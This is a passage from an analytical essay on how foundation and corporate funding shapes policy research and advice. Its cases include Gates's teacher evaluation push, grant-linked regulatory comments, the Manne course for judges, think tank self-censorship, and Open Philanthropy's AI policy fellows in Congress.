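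One reason may be that the ratings barely distinguished between teachers. By the end, most sites rated only 1% to 2% of their teachers as ineffective. Those teachers had become more likely to leave, but effective teachers were no more likely to stay. High school English results improved in Pittsburgh and the charter schools, while maths results for younger pupils in the charter schools got worse. Stecher and colleagues quote a saying from the testing world to the effect that measuring something does not improve it.

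The policy's rapid adoption seriously limited their comparison, which was the best test of whether adopting it was a good idea. Three of the four states involved introduced similar evaluation rules during the study, so the comparison schools were getting some of the same treatment. If, for example, the partnerships raised scores by 3 points and the new state rules raised them by 2 points in the comparison schools, the evaluation would show a gain of only 1 point.

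Bleiberg and colleagues could avoid this problem by comparing whole states, because states introduced their reforms in different years and six never did. If scores rose by 2 points in a state after its 2013 reform, and also rose by 2 points in states that hadn't reformed, the estimated effect would be zero. The researchers compared test results from nearly every school district in the country between 2009 and 2018. They also checked high school graduation and college enrolment.

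The published version of *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on average. It rules out gains as small as 1.2 percentage points in graduation and college enrolment and 0.017 standard deviations in test scores, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 50.7th. Controlling for other school reforms of the same years did not change the result, nor did using a national test with no consequences for schools.

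This is strong evidence against the policy states adopted, but weaker evidence against the one reformers had wanted. Simulations had predicted gains of 0.018 to 0.045 standard deviations if schools dismissed a fifth to two-fifths of certain groups of new teachers for low value-added scores. In practice, fewer than 1% of teachers nationally received an unsatisfactory rating, and dismissals were rare. Many principals had neither the time nor the training to give useful feedback on lessons in every subject. Teachers felt less secure and less satisfied in their jobs, and their pay didn't rise to compensate.

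Washington, DC, came closer to the original idea, with large bonuses and a meaningful number of dismissals. Blazar (2025), in *Learning from teacher evaluations that work*, finds that the city's system improved overall performance, though results for teachers were unequal by race and experience. Bleiberg and colleagues, in the 2023 version of their paper, also estimated gains of 0.09 standard deviations in maths and 0.07 in English across six districts and states, including Washington, that NCTQ had picked out as exemplary. But NCTQ chose those six partly because their results had improved, so the estimate may well be too high.

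According to the Hechinger Report's account of a 2021 version of the study, the reforms worked very well in about six states, and pupils' performance fell in another six. Some variation like this would appear by chance even if the reforms had no effect anywhere.

### Paying for the bad news

Gates paid for the evaluation that reported that its own initiative had failed, which counts in its favour. One test proposed earlier for the imaginary Halden Foundation was whether it would publish a study finding no harm from aircraft noise. Gates passed a version of that test, with $237 million of its own money at stake. A funder that only wanted experts to endorse its policy would have had little reason to hire outsiders who might embarrass it, so the foundation probably believed in the policy and wanted to know whether it worked.

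The foundation also changed direction before the final report came out. THE Journal's *Gates Foundation Pumping $1.7 Billion into Ed Programs over Next 5 Years* (2017) reports that Bill Gates announced the foundation's data collection would no longer focus on evaluating and rating teachers, although the foundation would still encourage the use of evaluation systems.

But the final report appeared in June 2018, after 44 states had put their reforms into effect. The federal government had stopped requiring teacher evaluation by 2015. The report could help later reformers, but it came too late to prevent this mistake. Others also paid most of the cost. About $360 million of the spending on the partnerships came from sources other than Gates, and Bleiberg and colleagues roughly estimate that public schools spend $2 billion a year on teacher evaluation.

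In the foundation's defense, the stimulus money was a rare opportunity that would have been gone long before any evaluation was finished. The old system hadn't passed a test of this kind either, since districts were paying extra for master's degrees that did little for pupils. But these points don't justify going straight to a national policy. The 2006 paper that Gates admired had proposed a trial in no more than ten willing states, which would have left at least forty others for comparison.

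## Statistical tests of whether money changes advice and decisions

Dates can show whether a single witness on teacher evaluation supported the policy before the first grant or only after it. Economists have made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale in two studies. One compares what non-profits told federal regulators when they had recently received money from a company and when they had not. The other compares how judges ruled before and after they took an economics course funded by companies and foundations.

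### Company grants and comments on federal rules

A US agency making a rule publishes a draft, usually takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, and then publishes the final rule with a discussion of the comments. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand and colleagues matched comments that organisations filed from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by the foundations of large companies. Their sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 non-profits that had commented at least once.

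The study covered every possible pair of a company and a non-profit in every year. On average, the two commented on the same rule in 0.175% of cases. If the company's foundation had given the non-profit money in that year or the year before, the rate was 1.17 percentage points higher, a gap more than six times the average rate. One innocent explanation is that companies give to non-profits that share their interests. Drug companies, for example, tend to give to health charities, and both care about drug rules.

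To deal with this, Bertrand and colleagues used fixed effects, which here means comparing each pair only with its own baseline. Suppose an airline and a health charity comment on the same rule in one of the eight years without a recent grant, and in two of the four years with one. The rise in their joint commenting, from 12.5% to 50%, counts towards the estimate. A pair that comments together every year, with or without a grant, adds nothing to it.

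With these baselines, the gap shrank from 1.17 points to 0.13. That is 76% of the average of 0.175, so a recent grant was associated with a 76% increase in the chance of joint commenting. Nearly nine-tenths of the original gap came from lasting differences between pairs, as one would expect if companies mostly give to groups that share their interests.

A charity that hires a policy director may start to comment on more rules and win more grants at the same time. To account for such changes, the strictest version of the test also uses a separate baseline for each company and each non-profit in each year, and the increase is still 46%. In that version, grants that arrived the year after a comment had no association with joint commenting. This makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the timing and counts against the idea that companies pay non-profits afterwards as a reward.

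Bertrand and colleagues then used software to compare the wording of the comments. After a grant, a non-profit's comment was 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar to its donor's than usual for that pair. This would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd, and the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The evidence that grants affect what non-profits say is therefore much weaker than the evidence that grants affect whether they comment.

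Regulators seem to have noticed the extra comments. When several companies commented on the same rule, the agency's discussion was closer to the wording of those whose recent grantees also commented, by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that customarily name commenters also named these companies 33% more often. Controlling for each company's spending on lobbying the agency left the estimates almost unchanged. But an agency that rejects a company's argument at length will also use much of the company's vocabulary and name it often, so these results measure attention and don't show that the rule itself moved towards the company.

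### Comments for sale, or comments made affordable

Bertrand and colleagues suggest that these patterns could arise either because grants change what non-profits say or because grants pay for the staff time to say it.

Some of the cases they describe fit the first reading well. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it filed comments with the state regulator that repeated the company's lobbying material word for word. Its director later said that "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the utilities. The NAACP's St. Louis branch criticised coal to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then asked Peabody Coal why its usual grant hadn't come. The company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Other charities that heard about this reply could start censoring themselves without ever receiving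 one.

These cases became public because journalists and campaigners were looking for abuses, so they can't show how common such deals are. Other evidence fits the second reading better. Bertrand and colleagues also measured how negative each comment was, to check that grantees weren't using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. They found no sign of that. But if grants bought opinions, one would also expect a grantee's tone to move towards its donor's, and it didn't measurably do so. (Counting negative words is a crude way to identify a position, so this is only mild evidence.)

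An internal budget document from the oil company Mobil's foundation lists what the company expected to gain from most of its grants for 1994. One recommended grant was $12,500 for Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis. The centre had already pointed out safety risks from strict fuel economy standards, so Mobil did not need to change the centre's position.

Similar wording also doesn't show who influenced whom. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable housing and credit for minorities. The next year, both objected that a proposed mortgage rule would shut out borrowers who couldn't make large down payments. Greenlining's chief executive told Chicago Booth's magazine, in *Lobbying’s Secret Frontier*, that funding had never influenced its advocacy. When banks' comments resemble its recommendations, Greenlining takes this as evidence that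 its advocacy has worked. That could be true, and the software can't rule it out, because it would give the same score whichever side had borrowed from the other.

Companies probably do some of both, with most of the money going to groups that already agree with them. Either way, as in the model of selective subsidy, a regulator who doesn't know about the grants sees more independent support than there is. Such support is useful to companies. Chicago Booth also describes a study of 4,700 bills in Congress by the political scientist Geoff Lorenz, which found that the variety of interests behind a bill better predicted whether a committee would consider it than the number of groups or the amount of money did.

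### The Manne course for federal judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started an economics course for federal judges, which ran until 1998. Companies and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. Manne recalled writing to eleven large corporations to ask for $10,000 each, stressing antitrust law, and receiving ten cheques within a few weeks. The course paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel, and they could bring their families. Classes lasted at least two weeks and sometimes ran until ten at night. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time, and the more liberal Paul Samuelson.

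Almost half of all federal judges eventually attended the course. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) estimates its effect on their rulings using difference-in-differences, the kind of comparison that Bleiberg and colleagues made between states that reformed teacher evaluation in different years. American courts were becoming more conservative anyway, so simply comparing judges' rulings before and after the course would have mixed its effect with that trend.

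Suppose Judge A attends the course in 1980, and her votes against federal agencies rise from 40% of cases before it to 58% after. Over the same period, the rate for Judge B, who sits on the same court but does not attend until 1985, rises from 42% to 45%. Something that affected the whole court probably explains 3 points of Judge A's 18-point increase, so the estimated effect of the course is 15 points. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so the two judges should have had similar cases.

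This calculation gives the wrong answer if judges chose to attend when their views were already changing. Judge A might have come to distrust regulators in 1979 and signed up for that reason, in which case her votes would have changed even without the course. The calculation would also be wrong if Manne had picked the judges who seemed most receptive.

The admission rule reduces both problems. Manne invited every federal judge to apply and took them first come, first served. From 1977 into the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on their place in the queue. Ash and colleagues found that the party of the president who appointed a judge didn't predict when the judge attended, though older judges tended to go earlier. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges differed from attendees even before the course. Their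 main results therefore concern judges willing to spend two weeks studying economics, and mostly cover the first few years after the course.

The table gives their main estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors. The economics language measure shows how close an opinion's vocabulary is to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs".

| Outcome after the course | Estimated change | 95% range |
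|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal judges' opinions, before 1987 | up 0.47 standard deviations | 0.12 to 0.83 |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | up 16 percentage points | 3 to 29 points |
| Trial judges' use of prison sentences | up 6 percentage points | 1 to 12 points |
| Length of trial judges' sentences | up 20% | 0% to 43% |

The result on agencies matters most for policy, but future attendees were already moving towards voting against agencies in the three years before the course. Despite the queue, some may have signed up because their views were changing. This earlier trend disappears under several reasonable changes to the method while the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the problem. The effect also doesn't hold up when courts and years with more cases count for more, instead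 of each judge's year counting equally.

They also calculate that the course could account for 10% of the rise in conservative rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. That figure is much less certain, because it depends on an estimated effect of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 7. The true contribution could easily be zero. On antitrust, which Manne had stressed to his donors, the researchers had only about 100 cases, and their estimates were mostly noise.

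### Whether good economics persuaded the judges

Ash and colleagues think the course worked because economics is a rigorous discipline and judges, as sceptical professionals, would have noticed propaganda. In their view, the lecturers were more believable because they had academic reputations to protect and couldn't say whatever the donors liked. The course taught a general way of thinking about costs and incentives, which judges could apply to many kinds of case.

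The judges' own comments support this. Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but said the course had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. He adopted their method despite disliking their politics, so he probably learned something from them. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later one of the Supreme Court's leading liberals, also praised the course.

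The sentencing results also fit, though less clearly. Prison sentences became about 8 percentage points more common for crimes unrelated to drugs and about 5 points more common for drug crimes, but the drug-crime estimate was not statistically significant. Friedman liked to open his lectures with the case for legalising drugs, so the judges may have been following his argument instead of just becoming harsher. However, the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error.

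There was no comparison course, so it's hard to separate the effect of the economics teaching from the effects of everything that came with it, including the material and event invitations the centre kept sending judges. Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Judges didn't use more statistical language in their opinions after the course and may have used less, which suggests that they took away economists' concepts more than their methods for testing them.

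The teaching also had a slant, though it all fell within mainstream economics. George Priest, one of the regular instructors, recalled that the liberal economists got topics far from their specialities, and said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Ash and colleagues also mention newer research suggesting that swift and certain punishment may deter crime more than severe punishment does. If so, judges who imposed more prison sentences to deter crime were applying an idea that economists later qualified.

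The donors paid for honest scholars, and the judges seem to have been persuaded by their arguments. But Manne chose which scholars taught which subjects, and a different choice could have led the same judges to different conclusions.

### What readers do when they learn who paid

Experiments can test how much knowing about a funder affects readers. For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed roughly 1,500 academic economists and 1,500 American adults. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed them. They then learned about a possible conflict of interest, such as a payment to the author, and said how it changed their trust.

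Trust in economics papers fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. These percentages are approximate because the researchers converted them from verbal answers, counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as 50%. All respondents also knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest. The comparisons between versions of a description are more reliable because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

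In one description, a researcher who studied a trading strategy had received money from a company that used it. Readers' trust in the researcher fell by 34% if the money was a research grant and by 40% if it was a consulting fee. A $10,000 fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Control over the work mattered far more than the amount. Trust fell by 52% if a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% if it had waived that right.

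For a foundation like Halden, this suggests that disclosing a grant's terms would inform readers more than disclosing its size. Readers would still have to guess how Halden chose its grantees, so a discount of about a third may be far too large or far too small.

People may also react less strongly to conflicts of interest when they make real decisions. Barrios and colleagues cite research by Leuz and co-authors on a service that picks out important new studies for family doctors. A disclosed conflict lowered a paper's chance of inclusion by 7% to 16.5%.

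How credible government analysts find a report depends heavily on whose name is on it, even when nobody mentions money. Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, asked 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provinces to rate the credibility of research summaries, and randomly switched the names of the organisations behind some of them. Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* reports results from the first round, in British Columbia. When a minimum wage paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, was attributed to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher credibility rating nearly quadrupled. When a real University of Toronto paper was attributed to a left-wing think tank, the odds fell by 68%.

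If 20% of analysts would call a report very credible, quadrupling the odds would raise that share to 50%. A funder that wants officials to believe its research therefore has a good reason to pay a university for it, because many readers will judge the research by the university's name alone.

Readers can't always check who funds a think tank. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 18 of the top 50 American think tanks disclose nothing about their funding.

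In politics, revealing that people give money can even help them get access. The Scholars Strategy Network describes an experiment in which a political group asked congressional offices for meetings and randomly varied how it described the people who would attend. When it called them donors, 19% got to see senior staff, compared with 5% when it called them constituents. These were campaign donors, so the result is weak evidence of how staff would treat a report with a foundation's name on it.

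### From companies and judges to foundations and fellows

Unlike the companies in *Hall of Mirrors*, an independent foundation has no profits at stake, and it may publish its grants. But a think tank that specialises in one subject may have only two or three possible funders, which gives it more reason to please them than a food bank with hundreds of donors has. Bertrand and colleagues found signs that grants had less effect on whether a group commented if it worked on research and policy, perhaps because such groups comment anyway. They call this result marginally significant at best, but if it holds, the 76% figure is too high for think tanks.

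A funder without a profit motive can still end up with favourable research. Barrios and colleagues cite a study by Fabo and co-authors of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds on a huge scale to support the economy. Papers by central banks' own researchers reported larger benefits than other papers did. Central banks make policy for the public, but their staff may still want the policy to have worked. (They may also simply know more about it.)

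The study of comments compares each grantee with a donor that also comments, so repeating it for a foundation would take a different design. If Halden left all the commenting to its grantees, researchers would have to compare each grantee's comments before and after its first grant, and check them against comments from similar groups that Halden had turned down.

The Manne course is a closer match. Some of its donors were foundations, and it shows that privately funded teaching can probably change what officials decide, at least for a few years. But Halden's scholarships go to researchers, who would still have to persuade somebody in power, while the judges who took the course made decisions themselves, had jobs for life and answered to no party leader. A member of Congress has less freedom than a judge on questions that divide the parties, though perhaps not much less on technical questions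 where neither party has a settled view.

Policy fellows are more like law clerks than like judges taking a course. Clerks are usually young lawyers who research cases and help draft opinions. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Bonica and co-authors, who found that changes in the ideology of a Supreme Court justice's clerks sometimes shift the justice's votes. So assistants can influence even an experienced official who chose them and can overrule them. A congressional office can also overrule a fellow, but an outside body pays the fellow and may have decided which candidates the office saw.

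The queue for the Manne course suggests a way to test a fellowship directly. If a programme has fewer fellows than offices that want one, and chance partly decides which offices get one first, researchers could compare those offices with the ones that get a fellow a year or two later. They would have to compare the bills each office introduced and the witnesses it suggested for hearings as well as its votes, because a fellow's work can matter without changing any votes.

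## What grantees and foundation staff say about pressure

Bertrand and colleagues could count the comments that non-profits filed after a grant, but not those they decided not to write. Researchers mostly have to learn about self-censorship by asking people, many of whom still depend on the funders and will only talk anonymously.

### Think tanks that write about nuclear weapons

*No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) surveys the funding of 45 of the world's top foreign policy think tanks. Effectively all took money from companies that work on nuclear weapons, governments whose defence strategy relies on such weapons, or both. The two researchers, at Sciences Po in Paris, also conducted interviews. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout write in *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025) that they spoke to "dozens" of current and former think tank staff, as well as grant managers.

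Most of these funders are not philanthropies, and some, such as missile manufacturers, lose sales if governments disarm. The government category probably includes most of NATO, so one small grant from a European foreign ministry might be enough to put a think tank on the list. Because all 45 took such money, the survey has no comparison group. Analysts may be cautious about disarmament because of who pays them, or because people who study deterrence tend to believe in it.

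The analysts Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed rarely reported outright censorship, though one described how a major funder's intervention had ended an entire project. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, the pair's own summary, reports that most of the analysts admitted to self-censorship and that all of them thought it a serious problem for the field. Egeland and Pelopidas think funders have the most influence through selective funding, by choosing which institutes and research topics to support.

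"Most" here means most of the people who agreed to talk. Suppose a field has 100 analysts, and 20 of them have held something back to please a funder. If half of those 20 agree to an interview, but only one in ten of the other 80 does, the researcher will interview ten analysts who censored themselves and eight who didn't. Most interviewees will report self-censorship even though four-fifths of the field's analysts don't practise it. People who have left a think tank may speak more freely, but some also have grievances. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* quotes a former analyst who described the think tank's output as "a kind of propaganda".

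The funders' own testimony is harder to dismiss because it doesn't flatter them. A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems had little interest in the research it paid for, and hoped recipients would think twice before saying anything that might harm the company. In *Why British foreign policy think tanks defend the status quo*, Sinclair quotes a former grant manager for the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed state as saying that funding potential critics "is a good option" for anyone who doesn't want a debate. Supporters of the hegemony thesis had to infer that motive from Ford's grants to people like Cardoso. The former official states it outright, but is talking about a defence ministry and doesn't show that the funding prevented debate.

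Foundations may interfere less with individual reports than companies and governments do. Leaked emails showed that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had let the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates comment on a draft report about Iran. The report's author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. Barry Pavel, who ran the centre that produced the report, said it worked through such issues with companies and governments but "not as much with foundations, they don't really weigh in like that". Pavel had an interest in making the practice sound routine, but no obvious reason to make up that difference.

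The pressure to get a grant renewed doesn't depend on a profit motive, though. A grant manager told Egeland and Pelopidas that recipients know they might lose their next grant "if they're very disloyal". At a panel discussion, the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Estefanía Terán Valdez described a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries, in which one in five received at least 80% of its money from a single donor. She argued that the way money arrives matters more for independence than who provides it. A think tank that gets $2 million from Halden as one five-year general grant has to worry about Halden's opinion once in that time. If the same money comes as ten six-month project grants, it has to worry ten times. (Some think tanks also refuse the most obvious conflicts, as RAND does with companies that mainly supply the US Defense Department.)

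### Inside four education foundations

Megan Tompkins-Stange, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, interviewed people on the funders' side for the book *Policy Patrons* (2016). The book compares the Gates and Broad foundations, both founded around 2000, with the much older Ford and W. K. Kellogg foundations. Tompkins-Stange conducted sixty interviews between 2010 and 2015, averaging about an hour each, according to Maribel Morey's (2016) review. The interviewees included a foundation president, directors and programme officers, along with some grantees, academics and consultants. Tompkins-Stange also worked for 18 months at a large foundation that she doesn't name.

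She found two styles of control. Gates and Broad usually set a policy goal themselves, then looked for organisations to carry it out, and they preferred to work with senior officials. In *Policy Patrons*, a Ford School talk about the book, she quotes one person as saying "We treat our grantees as contractors". Another said that before giving money to a school, Eli Broad needed to see test scores rise by at least 5% after one year. Kellogg and Ford left more decisions to grantees and preferred to start with community groups. Someone at Ford said that 95% of foundations "come up with the answer and sell it", and refused to do the same.

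These styles should produce different kinds of pressure. If Halden hires a group to promote a ban on night flights and the group comes to doubt that a ban would help, it can't act on that doubt without failing at the job. A group with a general grant to reduce the harm from aircraft noise could switch to soundproofing bedrooms and keep the money. But Halden would still have chosen the group, so the looser style doesn't prevent selective funding.

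A foundation also doesn't always keep to one style. Tompkins-Stange traces the differences between foundations partly to when they were set up, with the newer ones taking their methods from the technology business. Yet *What Gates and Broad Could Have Learned From Ford* (Tompkins-Stange, 2016) describes Ford's Gray Areas programme of the 1960s as run from the top, with too little involvement from residents. Four foundations are also too few to separate the effect of age from that of having a living founder, as both Gates and Broad did.

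In one interview, a Gates employee remembered a senior colleague remarking, with a twinkle in the eye, how lucky they were that the Obama administration's education agenda was so compatible with theirs. "We wouldn't take credit out loud even amongst ourselves," the employee said. Evidently some people at Gates believed they had influenced the government, though like Ford's officers in the 1950s they may have overrated their importance. The same employee was struck that the foundation could mobilise so many resources "without robust debate". This is better evidence, because staff can observe how much debate there was.

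Tompkins-Stange describes these foundations' staff as ethical people with good intentions but blind spots about wealth and power. She doesn't think the foundations were serving corporate interests. She worries that a school system short of money can't realistically turn down a Gates grant, which brings prestige and political connections as well as cash.

Tompkins-Stange (2016) took several years to gain her interviewees' trust. *Getting In* explains that she had promised them confidentiality and that mentors with standing in philanthropy had vouched for her. These assurances could bias the interviews in either direction. People with doubts may have been more willing to talk, but an outsider with worse connections might have heard from harsher critics. She also quotes two writers on philanthropy who say that good programme officers learn not to disclose doubt, confusion or dissatisfaction,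 so even candid interviewees may have understated their disagreements.

Tompkins-Stange defends anonymity by arguing that "if you give people a mask, they will tell you the truth". Anonymous sources may also use it to settle a score or exaggerate their role. Morey, a historian who works from foundation archives, points out that footnotes let later scholars find her sources and question her reading of them. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s reviewer of *Policy Patrons* accepted that the staff would not have talked without anonymity, but was still frustrated that the book consisted almost entirely of unattributed quotations. Tompkins-Stange told the journalist Rachel Cohen that most of the response had been positive, including from the foundations, although she had heard nothing from Broad.

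Michael Hartmann, who worked at the Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee for almost twenty years, spoke under his own name at the Quincy panel. He said that foundations usually ask on their application forms who else supports the applicant. At Bradley, he and his colleagues were reassured when another foundation had already given money, though they asked more questions when they saw certain names. If other foundations do the same, a think tank that offends one funder may find the next one more hesitant, even if the two funders never speak.

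### The malaria "cartel" memo

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), described a similar problem among scientists in a memo to the organisation's director-general, Margaret Chan. The memo was about the Gates Foundation, which had put about $1.2 billion into fighting malaria since 2000. The New York Times obtained the memo and reported on it in February 2008.

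According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008), Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", each with research funding linked to that of others in the group. The newspaper report *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* gives his view that they therefore had an interest in protecting one another's work, and that independent reviews of research proposals were becoming harder to get. He also objected to the foundation's determination to have its favoured research guide the WHO's recommendations.

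This could happen without anyone giving an order. Suppose a foundation supports 70 of the 100 specialists in a field, and a journal or agency picks three of the 100 at random to review a proposal. The chance that the foundation supports none of the three is about 2.5%. All three may review honestly, but each would have some reason to go easy on a colleague who might review their own proposal next year.

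Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that it did not second-guess scientists or "hold captive" the ones it backed. "We encourage a lot of external review," he said. Yamada and Kochi could both have been right, since a foundation can get many external reviews, most of them from people it also funds. A list of the reviewers and their grants would have largely settled the matter.

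Kochi was well placed to see such a problem and put his name to the complaint, but he was also a party to the dispute. In 2007, Bill and Melinda Gates had called for malaria to be eradicated, and a news report reproduced by IDDO says Kochi went further than other sceptics by calling the goal counterproductive. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Does Gates's Money Buy Too Much Influence?* (2008) suggested that he might simply have feared that the WHO would lose influence, but allowed that he could still be right. The WHO quickly said that the memo did not represent its views, according to the blog post *Science: money = influence* (2008).

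Critics also questioned Kochi's own handling of evidence. That same month, he told the New York Times that child deaths from malaria had fallen by 50% to 60% in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) repeats a complaint from another blog, Aid Watch, that he had rushed a dubious report to the press. His memo is therefore little more than a good reason to investigate. He seems to have wanted more evidence himself, since Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reports that the memo went to the heads of other health agencies with a request for similar experiences. A few detailed replies would have been stronger evidence than the memo.

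Later reporting supports the broader part of Kochi's worry, that one funder's goals could steer a field. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes how, after the call for eradication, the foundation heavily emphasized a vaccine to stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. People who received it could still catch malaria. Such a vaccine makes sense for eradication, but much less for protecting the person vaccinated. This is evidence about which research got money, not about whether reviewers were going easy on one another.

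### The warnings over "Democratising Risk"

The best-known complaint of this kind about effective altruism comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who researched existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Effective altruists supplied most of the field's researchers and money. By 2021, Cremer and Kemp, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense", as Cremer later wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). In their paper "Democratising Risk", they argued that the field had adopted a "techno-utopian approach", which treats developing technology as far as possible as plainly good, and had neglected more common moral outlooks.

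They said people in the field had warned them that the paper could cost them and their institutions funding, and had advised them not to publish it. They released it anyway, under their own names. Kemp told MIT Technology Review (*Inside effective altruism*, 2022) that a small number of funders with "a very particular ideology" select the ideas they like, "consciously or unconsciously".

The warnings, which readers could easily mistake for threats from funders, came from colleagues, often senior scholars, who privately told the pair what they feared funders might do. Other effective altruists were quick to point this out. The episode is therefore good evidence that some experienced people in the field expected funders to punish critics, but not that any funder did. If a junior researcher drops a paper because of such a warning, the paper is lost even if the funder would not have minded. The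 fear was understandable, since Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer and one of the field's donors, had co-founded the centre where Kemp worked.

Some effective altruists also replied that their movement is unusually open to criticism, and asked which other critics had suffered for speaking up. A group of members writing anonymously answered that fear keeps such criticism from appearing, so of course there are few examples. That is logically sound, but it would excuse the lack of examples in a perfectly tolerant movement just as well. (The group's own anonymity shows that its members were afraid, but not that they needed to be.)

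The movement's organisations responded partly with money. MIT Technology Review reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for critiques in June 2022, and that the Future Fund, a grant-maker created by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. Such large prizes for disagreement are unusual, and they suggest that these funders did not want only praise. But a contest rewards criticism that the organisers have asked for. Cremer and Kemp objected to how much the funders decided, and a researcher who agrees might still hesitate to say so in a grant application.

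In 2023, after Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed, Cremer criticised the movement again. In a forum discussion that Griffes (2023) opened, one reader thought the essay raised legitimate concerns despite "a few potshots" and hoped that Cremer would stay involved. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?* expressed surprise that effective altruists had not publicly discussed Cremer's proposed reforms more. Neither reaction looks like retaliation, but both came from forum readers, who don't award grants.

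A survey could be more informative if it included people who don't need the movement's money. Researchers could anonymously ask everyone who works on existential risk what they think of the field's methods, then check what each group has published. If tenured professors and people on government grants held the same doubts as the movement's grantees but published them three times as often, fear of losing money would be a likely reason. If both groups published their doubts equally often, the senior scholars who warned Cremer and Kemp were probably too pessimistic.

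## AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Researchers like Cremer and Kemp mostly write papers, which officials can ignore. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of their field, has also paid for specialists to work in congressional offices. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought wide attention to Open Philanthropy's funding of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a little-known non-profit founded in 2022.

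### The hosts and the wording of 2022

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two fellows present.

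None of these offices denied having a fellow, but it is much less clear what the fellows did. Young's office told Politico that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. The Commerce Committee's fellow mostly worked on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip-making and research, before getting a permanent job with the committee. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office didn't reply.

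Open Philanthropy lists the January 2022 grant that started the programme as $2,869,940 for 15 fellows. That is about $191,000 per fellow, though the grant also covered running costs and payments to some hosts. Ten of the fellows went to think tanks, university centres and other non-profits, three to federal agencies, and only two to Congress. One went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital civil liberties group, which would be an unlikely placement for someone whose job was to spread alarm about human extinction. By October 2023, Politico had identified six congressional offices and committees that had taken fellows.

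Bordelon also found a document about the fellowship that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It promised to value "ideological diversity" and said it did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's web page about the fellowship no longer had the sentence about shared interests.

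Spokespeople for both organisations said that neither screened candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. This is compatible with the 2022 wording, because being interested in a risk is different from thinking it likely, but the two usually go together. Suppose 30% of all AI specialists, and 75% of those with a special interest in catastrophes, think that preventing a catastrophe should be the government's top priority in AI. If a programme asked for that interest and then picked fellows at random from the people who had it, about 75% of its fellows would hold that view. This would be selective funding without a test of belief, and it could happen even if the people running the programme wanted a mixture of views.

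### From application to permanent job

Horizon has since dropped Open Philanthropy's name from the programme and made it much bigger. In its call for 2027 fellows, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon cites a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

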